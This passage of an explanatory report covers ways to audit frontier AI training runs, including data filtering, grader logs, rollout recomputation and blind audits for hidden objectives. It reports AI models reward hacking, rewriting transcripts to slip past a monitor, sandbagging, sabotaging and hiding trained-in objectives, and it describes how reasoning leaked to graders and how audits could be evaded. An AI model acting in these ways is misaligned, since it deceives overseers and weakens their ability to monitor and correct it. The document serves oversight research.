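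If they find nothing hazardous, they can still put an upper bound on the share of hazardous documents. When a share p of documents is hazardous, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a clean sample of one million shows with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below about 3 per million. The classifier misses a tenth of hazardous documents, which raises the bound to 3.3 per million, or about 167,000 hazardous documents in the run. Lowering the bound to 1,000 documents would require a sample of about 167 million.

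It may be better to search all the training data. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s to process data for a 550-billion-token run. At the same rate, 50 trillion tokens would take about 260,000 chip-hours, or $520,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is 0.3 per cent of the chip-hours in the example's pretraining. The share was larger in the original study, where filtering took the equivalent of 18 per cent of the training chip-hours by the team's figures. It accounted for less than 1 per cent of the training FLOP, so it probably used the chips less efficiently than training did.

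A full search removes the sampling error, but the classifier can still make mistakes. To estimate how many hazardous documents it misses, the auditor could add 300 known ones to a copy of the data and count how many the search finds. The added documents should vary in form. *Deep Ignorance* rewrote scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles because nearly all its labelled examples were papers. A classifier trained without examples from one branch of biology might still miss that whole branch, and the added documents would reveal this only if some of them came from it.

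The search should also cover fine-tuning data. Filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models resist up to 10,000 steps of later training on biothreat-related text, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning could undo filtering relatively easily in protein models. A clean pretraining set is weak evidence about what a model can do after further training.

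### Text written by other models

A text file doesn't show who or what wrote it. If the fine-tuning data included the second model's 10 billion tokens of answers, the search should catch the openly hazardous ones. But it could miss answers that look harmless, even if the plan allowed only text from approved models.

For each synthetic dataset, the developer should therefore record the model that generated it, a fingerprint of that model's weights, the prompts, the settings and the random seed. The auditor can then regenerate some of the text. If the software gives repeatable results, the new text should match the recorded text exactly. Otherwise, the auditor can check whether the named model assigns the recorded text about the same probability as its own output. For a model as large as the one in the example, regenerating 1 per cent of the answers would take about 450 chip-hours at 5 per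 cent utilisation. The auditor should also search the prompts, because a developer could paste hazardous papers into them and have an approved model paraphrase them.

Text from outside sources is harder to trace because web pages and purchased datasets may contain unlabelled model-written passages. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggests that models can help infer missing origins, but warns that the models may invent them. A realistic plan might limit the developer's promise to synthetic data that it made or commissioned, and require suppliers to declare what they know about the rest.

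### Inspecting confidential data

The auditor may not be free to copy the data, because it can include customers' conversations, personal information and works with restrictive licenses. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor can see everything and will keep it secret, and leave confidentiality to future research.

A secure room at the developer's premises would solve part of this problem. Biologists could read the 1,050 flagged documents there and take away only their conclusions. To search billions of documents, the auditor could instead send a program to the data and receive only totals, such as the number of tokens read and documents flagged. The developer could inspect the program first to check that it sends out nothing else. The totals should cover large groups of documents, because a count for one document would reveal whether that document was in the data.

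Both sides need to know that the agreed program is the one running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how they can check this with a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and hardware attestation gives outsiders a hash of the enclave's software. They can interpret that hash only if they can build the software from its source code and get the same hash. Attestation proves which program ran, but the auditor still has to compare the input files with the fingerprints of the loaded batches.

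Some questions need judgement, such as whether the filter's code does what the plan describes. For these, *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts a language model in an enclave, where it reads the developer's files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits. The prototype checked whether the code for 21 computer science papers matched the papers' descriptions of it.

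This would work much better for a few thousand lines of filter code than for a training set. With the suggested limit of 50 file requests per question, a session allows 2,000 requests, while the training set has 50 billion documents. The developer also runs the search tool that the model uses, so a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that the data was excluded. The developer could also hide instructions in a file to influence the model's answer. Rowstron says that blocking such files is infeasible without making the audit less accurate, and relies on a signed record of everything the model read to expose the hidden instructions later.

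### The EU's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, covering every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for the main public datasets, the top 10 per cent of scraped web domains by amount of content, and the models that produced synthetic data. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers report the amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges and don't have to disclose the exact mix.

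A summary like this can't show that the exclusion in the example was followed, because hazardous papers could come from the other 90 per cent of domains, or from a private dataset that the developer may describe only in general terms. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that developers don't have to say how they filtered out works whose owners had reserved their rights. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the model was trained on particular content.

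The summary is more useful as a public statement to compare with the confidential records. If it lists no synthetic data but the logs show 10 billion tokens of it, the developer has to explain the difference. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the summary is due only when the model goes on the EU market, so the developer may write it after the run, when it already knows what it might want to hide.

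Developers were slow to publish public summaries of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by January 2026, counting one Microsoft document that wasn't labelled as a summary, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, the open Swiss model, scored highest, but the scores were based on reading the documents, not inspecting training data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, though it still finds vague and incomplete answers. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found in August that some recent models had no summary. For example, OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

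## Checking reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

For pretraining, an auditor can compare the loaded batches with a dataset that existed before the run. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because the model generates most of the text it learns from. The reviewer can therefore approve only the tasks and graders beforehand. In the example plan, this stage covers 2 trillion tokens, or about 100 million rollouts if the average rollout has 20,000 tokens.

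Many teams supply those tasks and graders. Each task comes as an environment, a package that includes the tools, the files and the grader. Redwood Research speculated that Anthropic came to expose its models' reasoning to graders because many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

A harmful change at this stage, such as a one-line edit to a grader, may also need almost no computing. The final model may combine several training branches. The K2 Team merged five experts in minutes, so a faulty grader in one expert's training could affect the merged model even if the records of every later stage were perfect.

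Developers also change this stage late, for good reasons. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how, after staff had tried an early version of the model, the company added environments that penalise behaviour such as taking extra permissions or destroying things during a clean-up. If an approved plan had listed the environments, adding these would have required an amendment.

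### What the record has to hold

| Record | What the developer keeps | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt, tools and files, with a version number | Whether the task changed after approval |
| Grader | Its code, or its weights and instructions if it is a model | Which behaviour earned a reward |
| Grader input | The exact text and files that the grader received | Whether the grader saw the reasoning |
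| Rollout | Every token, including reasoning and tool results, and the random seed | What the model did to earn its score |
| Reward | The raw score and any later adjustment | Whether somebody rescaled or replaced scores |
| Policy version | A fingerprint of the weights that wrote the rollout | Whether the model in training really wrote it |
| Update | The rollouts in each batch, and the weight given to each token | What the model learned from |
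| Order of stages | The parent of every checkpoint, and the proportions in any merge | Which branches fed the final model |

In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained. The chips that generate rollouts often run weights a few updates behind the latest, so a date alone doesn't identify which version of the policy produced a rollout.

The grader input needs its own entry because a rollout file can look right even when the grader received the wrong input. For example, the file may store the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, as the design requires, while the software joins them just before calling the grader.

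Text takes little storage. At four bytes a token, the example's rollouts would fill 8 terabytes, less than two full checkpoints, and copies of the grader inputs might double that. The policy versions take more room. If each update used 500 million tokens, there would be 4,000 versions, and at two bytes a weight they would fill 3.2 petabytes. The developer could keep one version in fifty, and the auditor could recompute any others it wanted.

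### How Anthropic's graders saw the reasoning

Under the example plan, graders will never see the model's reasoning. Researchers read that reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave those signs out.

Anthropic had a similar practice. In December, Anthropic (2025) revised its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, the company disclosed the error that had exposed reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's episodes (rollouts). It traced the error to three kinds of environment: using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them.

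The two earlier models with the same error were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The passage disclosing the error doesn't explain how anyone noticed it. Anthropic didn't know how much the exposure had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without being caught, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning had risen from about zero to 3.8 per cent.

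In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reported that technical errors had again exposed reasoning, in "a small fraction of episodes". The company's August risk report, quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put that fraction at 2.7 per cent. It also gave estimates for three models released between February and June, and lowered the figure for Mythos Preview from 8 per cent to 5.1 per cent. The new figure counts only leaked episodes that the company then trained on, which may explain the drop.

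All the August figures are lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed, then found more. According to thezvi, the company now thinks the leaks substantially damaged people's ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though it sees no sign that the reasoning became less faithful.

Redwood Research had judged in the spring that a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. It thought a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most faulty environments before training. It credited Anthropic with reporting the problem openly, and accepted that the company's safety case didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so the lapse might not be typical of Anthropic's other safety work. That second estimate looks optimistic given the August report, since Anthropic was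 by then searching for leaks and still finding new ones.

### OpenAI's case

In the same article, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. OpenAI then disclosed in May 2026 that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect training on reasoning automatically, run it on past training runs, and found that graders had seen reasoning during the training of several models already released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written after OpenAI shared a draft of its findings, gives the share of GPT-5.4 Thinking rollouts affected as 1.5 per cent.

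OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect, and offered three kinds of evidence:

- **Grader scores.** Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly.
- **Monitorability.** A score for how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
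- **Deliberate exposure.** OpenAI ran experiments that graded reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But it disputed whether these measurements could detect a rare effect. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked down only those, this would affect 1.5 rollouts in every 100,000 across the whole run (the review gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error). In a run of 100 million rollouts, the model would be trained 1,500 times not to mention that desire, yet its general monitorability score might not change at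 all.

The review estimated the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3 per cent. It couldn't refine this estimate much because the answer depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which is a commercial secret. An auditor with the training records would know how much was done.

Redwood Research considered how OpenAI's evidence would look to a reader who assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to reassure people, and found it "absolutely not convincing" by that standard. The finding wasn't a complaint about OpenAI's cooperation, since OpenAI had answered the most important questions in a revised version. But an auditor who suspects concealment has to apply the same standard, and so can't rely on the developer's summary of its own investigation.

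Training can also put pressure on a model's reasoning without any grader seeing it. The review mentions fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models whose reasoning was already unreliable, and rewards for good answers that also affect how the model reasons. According to the review, either could matter more than the accidental grading. Anthropic also describes selecting some fine-tuning data from older models' transcripts with filters that had access to the reasoning. The example plan's promise wouldn't cover those filters, because it mentions only graders. A reviewer who wants to keep the reasoning free of this pressure should make the promise cover filters too.

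### How many grader inputs to read

A sample of 100 grader inputs, enough for the fault that Anthropic reported in April, would be less reliable for most of the later cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one affected episode when a share p of them is affected, the auditor needs:

**n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p)**

| Case | Share affected | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs for a 95% chance |
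|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April figure | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August figure | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August figure | 0.2% | 18% | 1,500 |
| Opus 4.6, separate earlier error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

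These numbers hold only if whoever reads the inputs knows to look for reasoning and recognises it. Redwood Research suspects that poor communication about the goal was part of the problem at Anthropic.

According to a news item on the investment site Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to bring leakage below 0.1 per cent of episodes. Confirming that would take about 3,000 clean inputs. Leakage at 0.1 per cent would still expose 100,000 rollouts in the example run, and that rate is a hundred times the threshold of one in 100,000 suggested earlier for accidental breaches.

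Sampling from every environment is more efficient than sampling episodes at random, because these faults are usually in the code of particular environments. If the example run uses 5,000 environments, five grader inputs from each would total 25,000 and would expose every environment that leaks each time it runs, however rarely the developer used it. The auditor should take new samples whenever a grader changes. Random samples are still useful for intermittent faults, such as a leak that happens only when a tool times out.

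If the developer has kept every grader input, software can search all of them for long passages copied from the reasoning field, which removes the sampling error. The search would miss summaries and paraphrases of the reasoning. It would also raise false alarms where the model had repeated its reasoning in the answer, which graders are allowed to see.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research suggests a test that doesn't depend on recognising copied text. An auditor could run it like this:

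1. Pick rollouts at random and grade each one several times, to learn how much the score varies by itself.
2. Replace the reasoning in each rollout and leave the answer and the tool calls untouched.
3. Put the altered rollouts through the complete grading software, including the code that assembles the grader's input.
4. Compare the scores. If they move by more than the usual variation, the reasoning is reaching the reward somehow.

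This would catch a summary as well as a copy, but the results would be noisy. In its review of OpenAI's evidence, Redwood Research supposes that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 per cent of the time. If so, an auditor would need about 5,300 comparisons with the original reasoning and as many with altered reasoning to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in disagreement to 4 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 3.1 per cent, it would need about 460,000 of each.

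Some of the replacement passages should contain an admission of cheating, because a grader that reacts only to such admissions will give the same score if the auditor swaps one dull passage for another.

### Reading what the graders rewarded

An approved grader that receives only the inputs it should can still reward cheating. Detecting this requires reading the rollouts, and with 100 million of them, a model would have to do most of the reading.

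Anthropic tested a main component of its own monitor on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90 per cent of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe. The hacks it did not reliably catch included a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts to avoid detection, and was given up to 50 attempts and shown the monitor's reasoning. About 40 per cent of the hacks dropped below the threshold for severe. Anthropic calls these conditions unrealistically adversarial for its own training, but they are closer to what an auditor would face if a developer edited its rollouts before handing them over.

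### Recomputing a rollout

The checks so far assume that the model in training generated the recorded rollouts. In the example, the developer could take the second model's biology answers, label them as rollouts and train on them. The auditor can check the label by loading the policy version named in the record and recomputing some of the text.

The simplest check is to regenerate the text and compare, as with synthetic data. The results can differ because a server handles many requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and so the rounding. One changed token then alters everything after it. Batch-invariant inference, developed in 2025, fixes this by keeping the order of addition the same for every token regardless of the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models,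 have adopted this method, but that it reduces how much work the chips can do in parallel. The paper instead proposes generating text in the ordinary fast way, checking it with a fixed order of addition, and going back whenever the two disagree. Detent, mentioned earlier, also replays rollouts exactly.

The auditor can also run the finished text through the model instead of generating it again, because a model can read text much faster than it can write it. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the machine that generates the text also saves a compact code for the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The code takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor then runs the text through the model and checks that the resulting activations are close enough to those recorded in the code. In tests on several hardware set-ups, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical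 precision, with no false alarms.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) applied this to a reinforcement learning run whose rollouts came from machines the organisers had no reason to trust. Validators checked the computation, the sampling and the plausibility of the data. They needed to examine only a random selection of batches, because the machines' operators didn't know which batches would be checked and lost money on any that failed.

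*INTELLECT-2* reports that checking can run up to 100 times as fast as generation. In the example run, checking could be at most 20 times as fast, because the chips already generate text at 5 per cent of their peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, reading all 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, compared with 9 million to generate them. Checking a random 1 per cent of the tokens would take 11,000 chip-hours, or about $22,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The activation codes for the whole run would fill 16 terabytes.

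*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that matching activations show only that a text is consistent with a pass through the model, not that the model's own sampling chose the words. The developer could therefore feed the second model's biology answers through the approved model, save the resulting activations, and pass the test.

The random seed helps to close this gap. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a random number decides between them. If the model gives "yes" 60 per cent and "no" 40 per cent, a random number of 0.37 might select "yes". An auditor with the same seed gets the same 0.37, so a recorded "no" would need explaining. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares each recorded token with the one that a trusted copy of the model would have chosen, allowing for small differences from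 rounding. Within 300 tokens, this method could distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly. The developer needs to provide only the text and the seed.

Text from a different model should fail this test much sooner than text from a compressed copy of the right model. A developer could still try many seeds and keep the rollout it liked best, so the plan should fix each seed in advance, for instance by deriving it from the task's fingerprint and the training step. If the developer has kept no seeds, the auditor would have to use statistical tests that compare many outputs with what the named model usually produces, and these provide much less evidence about any single rollout.

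Tool results may not be reproducible because, for example, a web page may have changed since the run. The auditor therefore has to replay the recorded result and either trust it or check it against network traffic recorded at the edge of the data centre. If a grader is a model, the auditor can recompute its outputs.

### Proofs of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses a fixed dataset, so the methods for pretraining mostly carry over, including repeating intervals of training and limiting the allowed differences, as in OVIG. A customer who can't see the provider's records can use a check that takes less work. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues) adds a few examples to the training data, each with an unusual trigger phrase at the end of the prompt and an improbable signature phrase at the start of the answer. After fine-tuning, the customer sends about ten of the triggers and counts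 the signatures in the answers.

The main tests used open models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the planted examples made up 0.5 per cent of each dataset. A provider who hadn't trained on them had around a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing by guessing, and training on them didn't reduce performance on ordinary tasks. An auditor could plant examples among the example plan's safety demonstrations if the reviewer accepted a harmless hidden response in the finished model.

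A pass shows that the model learned from the planted examples, but not that the developer used all the other demonstrations or added no data of its own. A developer who recognised the planted examples could train on those alone. Zhang and colleagues note that a failure doesn't prove the provider skipped the data. In a frontier run, later reinforcement learning might have weakened the response.

A run can use the complete dataset and still teach the model the wrong behaviour. thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a fine-tuning set for Mythos 5 in which the model misbehaves and then reports what it did. Anthropic meant to train the model only on the reporting, but a bug gave full weight to all of the model's turns, so it also learned the misbehaviour. When testers started the model's reply with harmful text, it continued in the same way about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a similar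 point in training. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before that dataset was used. A fingerprint search would have missed the bug, just as it would miss masked demonstrations.

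## What the finished model can reveal about its training

The fine-tuning bug in Mythos 5 measurably changed the model's behaviour. Other departures from a plan may also change the finished model, and an auditor can look for some of these changes without trusting the developer's logs.

### Matching the released model to the record

First, the auditor has to confirm that the released model is the final model in the training records. The developer has submitted a fingerprint of the final weights, so the auditor can hash the weights on the servers and check that the two match. The example model takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would finish in about 13 minutes.

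Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to make it cheaper to run. This complicates the check because the compressed file has a completely different fingerprint. The auditor can compress the lodged checkpoint again and compare the results, but needs to know exactly how the developer compressed it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the necessary details, including the method, the calibration data, the layers left uncompressed, the software version and the hardware.

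Even with the recipe, honest attempts to rebuild the compressed file can differ slightly. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a mismatch then no longer implies tampering, and someone could alter between 0.02 and 0.2 per cent of the weights without detection. If the same range held for a model with 400 billion weights, that would be 80 million to 800 million weights. The developer can avoid much of this problem by also submitting a fingerprint of the compressed file, along with everything needed to rebuild it. Each later update needs its own fingerprint and a record of the training that produced it.

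An auditor who can reach the model only through its public service has to compare outputs instead, and these vary even among honest services. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 didn't match the released weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for ordinary variation and raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time on 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 trials, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting that a different model had written a tenth of the responses. The probabilities a model assigns to each token reveal more. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that they can expose quantising or a minor version change if the auditor has a reference copy, which the lodged checkpoint would provide.

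### Testing for shared ancestry

If the fingerprints don't match, the auditor can still test whether the released model descends from the declared one by comparing their hidden units. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, and random starting weights put them in no particular order. If two models started separately, unit 17 in one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than any other unit, whereas the two units will usually still be alike if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

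*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches each unit in one model to its closest counterpart in another, then calculates how likely the units' numbering would be to line up so well by chance. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens since the split.

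A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after training, which doesn't change the model's output. The team's second test realigns the units first and also works on models of different sizes. It identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had gone into a 3-billion-parameter one.

If a plan says that pretraining starts from random weights, the auditor can run these tests against the developer's earlier models and public ones, and a match would contradict the record. But the tests classify a model trained on another model's outputs as unrelated to it, so they wouldn't link the example model to the second model that wrote its biology answers. They would also miss an extra stage of fine-tuning, because the resulting model would still descend from the declared checkpoint.

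### Testing the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to link a finished model to a particular training run. Because a model's memory of a training text fades, its predictions should be a little better for texts that came later in its run. The team measures:

**the rank correlation between a text's position in the training order and (its log-probability under the finished model − its log-probability under an unrelated model)**

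Subtracting the unrelated model's figure corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model from a different run should show no correlation, whatever the data contained.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. With a million texts, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.003. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters against the training data order of the models they came from. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

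The test also exposed a false training record. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, lists a training dataset with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰) that the model was actually trained on the version with duplicates. An honest mix-up between the two datasets could explain the error, which an auditor who read only the documentation would have missed.

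This test needs only the finished model and the data order, whereas the memorisation tests described earlier need checkpoints from during the run. Using 64 million tokens, the team linked one model to an early part of its data, even though the model had since trained on another 544 billion tokens. Running 64 million tokens through the example model would take about 36 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The evidence was weaker for another model, which had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens, even when the team used 256 million tokens. The example's reinforcement learning stage is about as long as that further training, and nobody has shown how quickly reinforcement learning erases the signal in a frontier model.

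Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for a developer who suspects someone else of copying its model. In an audit, the developer being checked supplies the data order, so it could sort its texts by how well the finished model predicts them and claim that this was the training order. The auditor should therefore accept only an order that the developer submitted before the run. A pass would then be good evidence that the model, or an ancestor of it, was trained on the listed data, but the developer could still have added unlisted data.

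### Testing for a single document

An auditor looking for unlisted data might test whether the model was trained on a particular hazardous biology paper. This method, called membership inference, works poorly for single documents in a large dataset. A model may predict a paper's text well because the paper was in its training data, or because the data included fifty others on the same subject.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tests one of the strongest methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data, using models with up to a billion parameters. The method trains many extra models to learn how predictions change when a text is left out. In practical settings, it had less than a 70% chance of ranking a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it, compared with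 50% for guessing.

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 suspect papers, 100 of which were in the training data, and accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest. If the method scored 0.7 and its results followed bell curves, it would flag about 105 papers, but only about 6 of them would have been in the data. Using the method on the example model would also require training similar models, each at roughly the cost of the original run.

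Testing papers as a group works better, because the errors partly cancel out. If all 100 papers in a group were in the training data, their average test result would differ clearly from that of 100 comparable papers the model had never seen. But the auditor would have to find those comparison papers, and if the logs are unreliable, it is hard to be sure that any published paper was left out of training.

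### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Late training on one subject is easier to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They run 10,000 random web texts through both versions.
2. For each of the first few tokens, they average the difference between the two sets of activations.
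3. They translate this difference into the words most closely associated with it.
4. They also amplify the difference inside the fine-tuned model while it answers ordinary prompts.

The difference reveals the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts are unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking. Its difference translated into words such as "culinary", and when the team amplified it, the model's answer to an unrelated prompt turned into a cake recipe.

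The team examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 13 of them from other researchers' studies, with 1 to 32 billion parameters each. They asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

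This could help catch the 170-chip-hour fine-tuning job that compute accounting would miss. If the developer trained the finished model on only the 100,000 biology demonstrations, the activations might well reveal the subject. But the developer could hide the subject by mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text, which would take another 170 chip-hours. When Minder and colleagues did this, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace even without the added text.

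Researchers have used activations to find a data error in the training of a frontier model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into readable text. Using this method, the team found that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. This led them to suspect the fine-tuning data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. The method also produces false statements, so the team treats its output as hypotheses to check by other means.

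### Blind audits for hidden objectives

Researchers test auditing methods by training a model to hide something and asking people who don't know the secret to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model on documents about a made-up study of 52 flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Anthropic then taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and hide that behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams uncovered the hidden objective.

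AI agents have since repeated the exercise. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42 per cent. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read activations as text but had no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent using other tools.

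Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better with only the pretraining data than with the data from every stage. When given all the data, the agents mostly searched the post-training data, but the incriminating documents were in the pretraining data. An auditor who assumes that problems start in post-training could make the same mistake.

Two blind audits by human auditors had very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher looked for models that sabotaged Anthropic's work.

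| Audit | Access | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Transcripts, prompts and activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus permission to train the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Reports and transcripts from an automated auditor | Within 2 hours | 5 of 5 |

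The difference probably comes more from the models than from the auditors. Taylor's opponents designed their models to fool the team, and in the first phase the team wrongly accused all three innocent models. The saboteurs did not try to hide, yet only one of the three stood out in the automated auditor's overall results. The researcher caught the others by reading individual transcripts.

*AuditBench* measures this variation on a larger scale, with 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is correct. With the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, the agent succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Across all the tools, the average was 51 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22 per cent for the hardest, which were trained on examples of the behaviour and then given the stronger training against confessing.

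Later tools have done better on some of these models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83 to 91 per cent, but only on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. On a copy of Anthropic's 2025 test model, the add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them.

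It is unclear how well any of these rates would carry over to a frontier model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success with implanted behaviours may not transfer to ones that arise naturally. Some failures may also have occurred because the target models did not clearly show the behaviour they were supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller *AuditBench* models, and only 7 showed their supposed behaviour clearly enough to pass.

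### What it means to find nothing

If the example model reproduces a long passage from a hazardous paper that the plan excluded, and no approved document quoted that passage, this would refute the developer's claim, however good the developer's records looked. The model may still have been trained on the paper even if it reproduces none of it.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test finds something that is there. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that someone gave the model a hidden behaviour, and uses a test that never raises false alarms:

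| Chance that the test finds a real hidden behaviour | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8% |
| 58% | 4% |
| 91% | 1% |

The first row uses the average for the hardest *AuditBench* models, and in that row a clean result is almost no evidence that the run followed its plan. The auditor can measure a test's sensitivity by training copies of the example model on small amounts of excluded material, some of it disguised, and counting how many the test detects. This would still overstate the sensitivity if the developer had found a better disguise.

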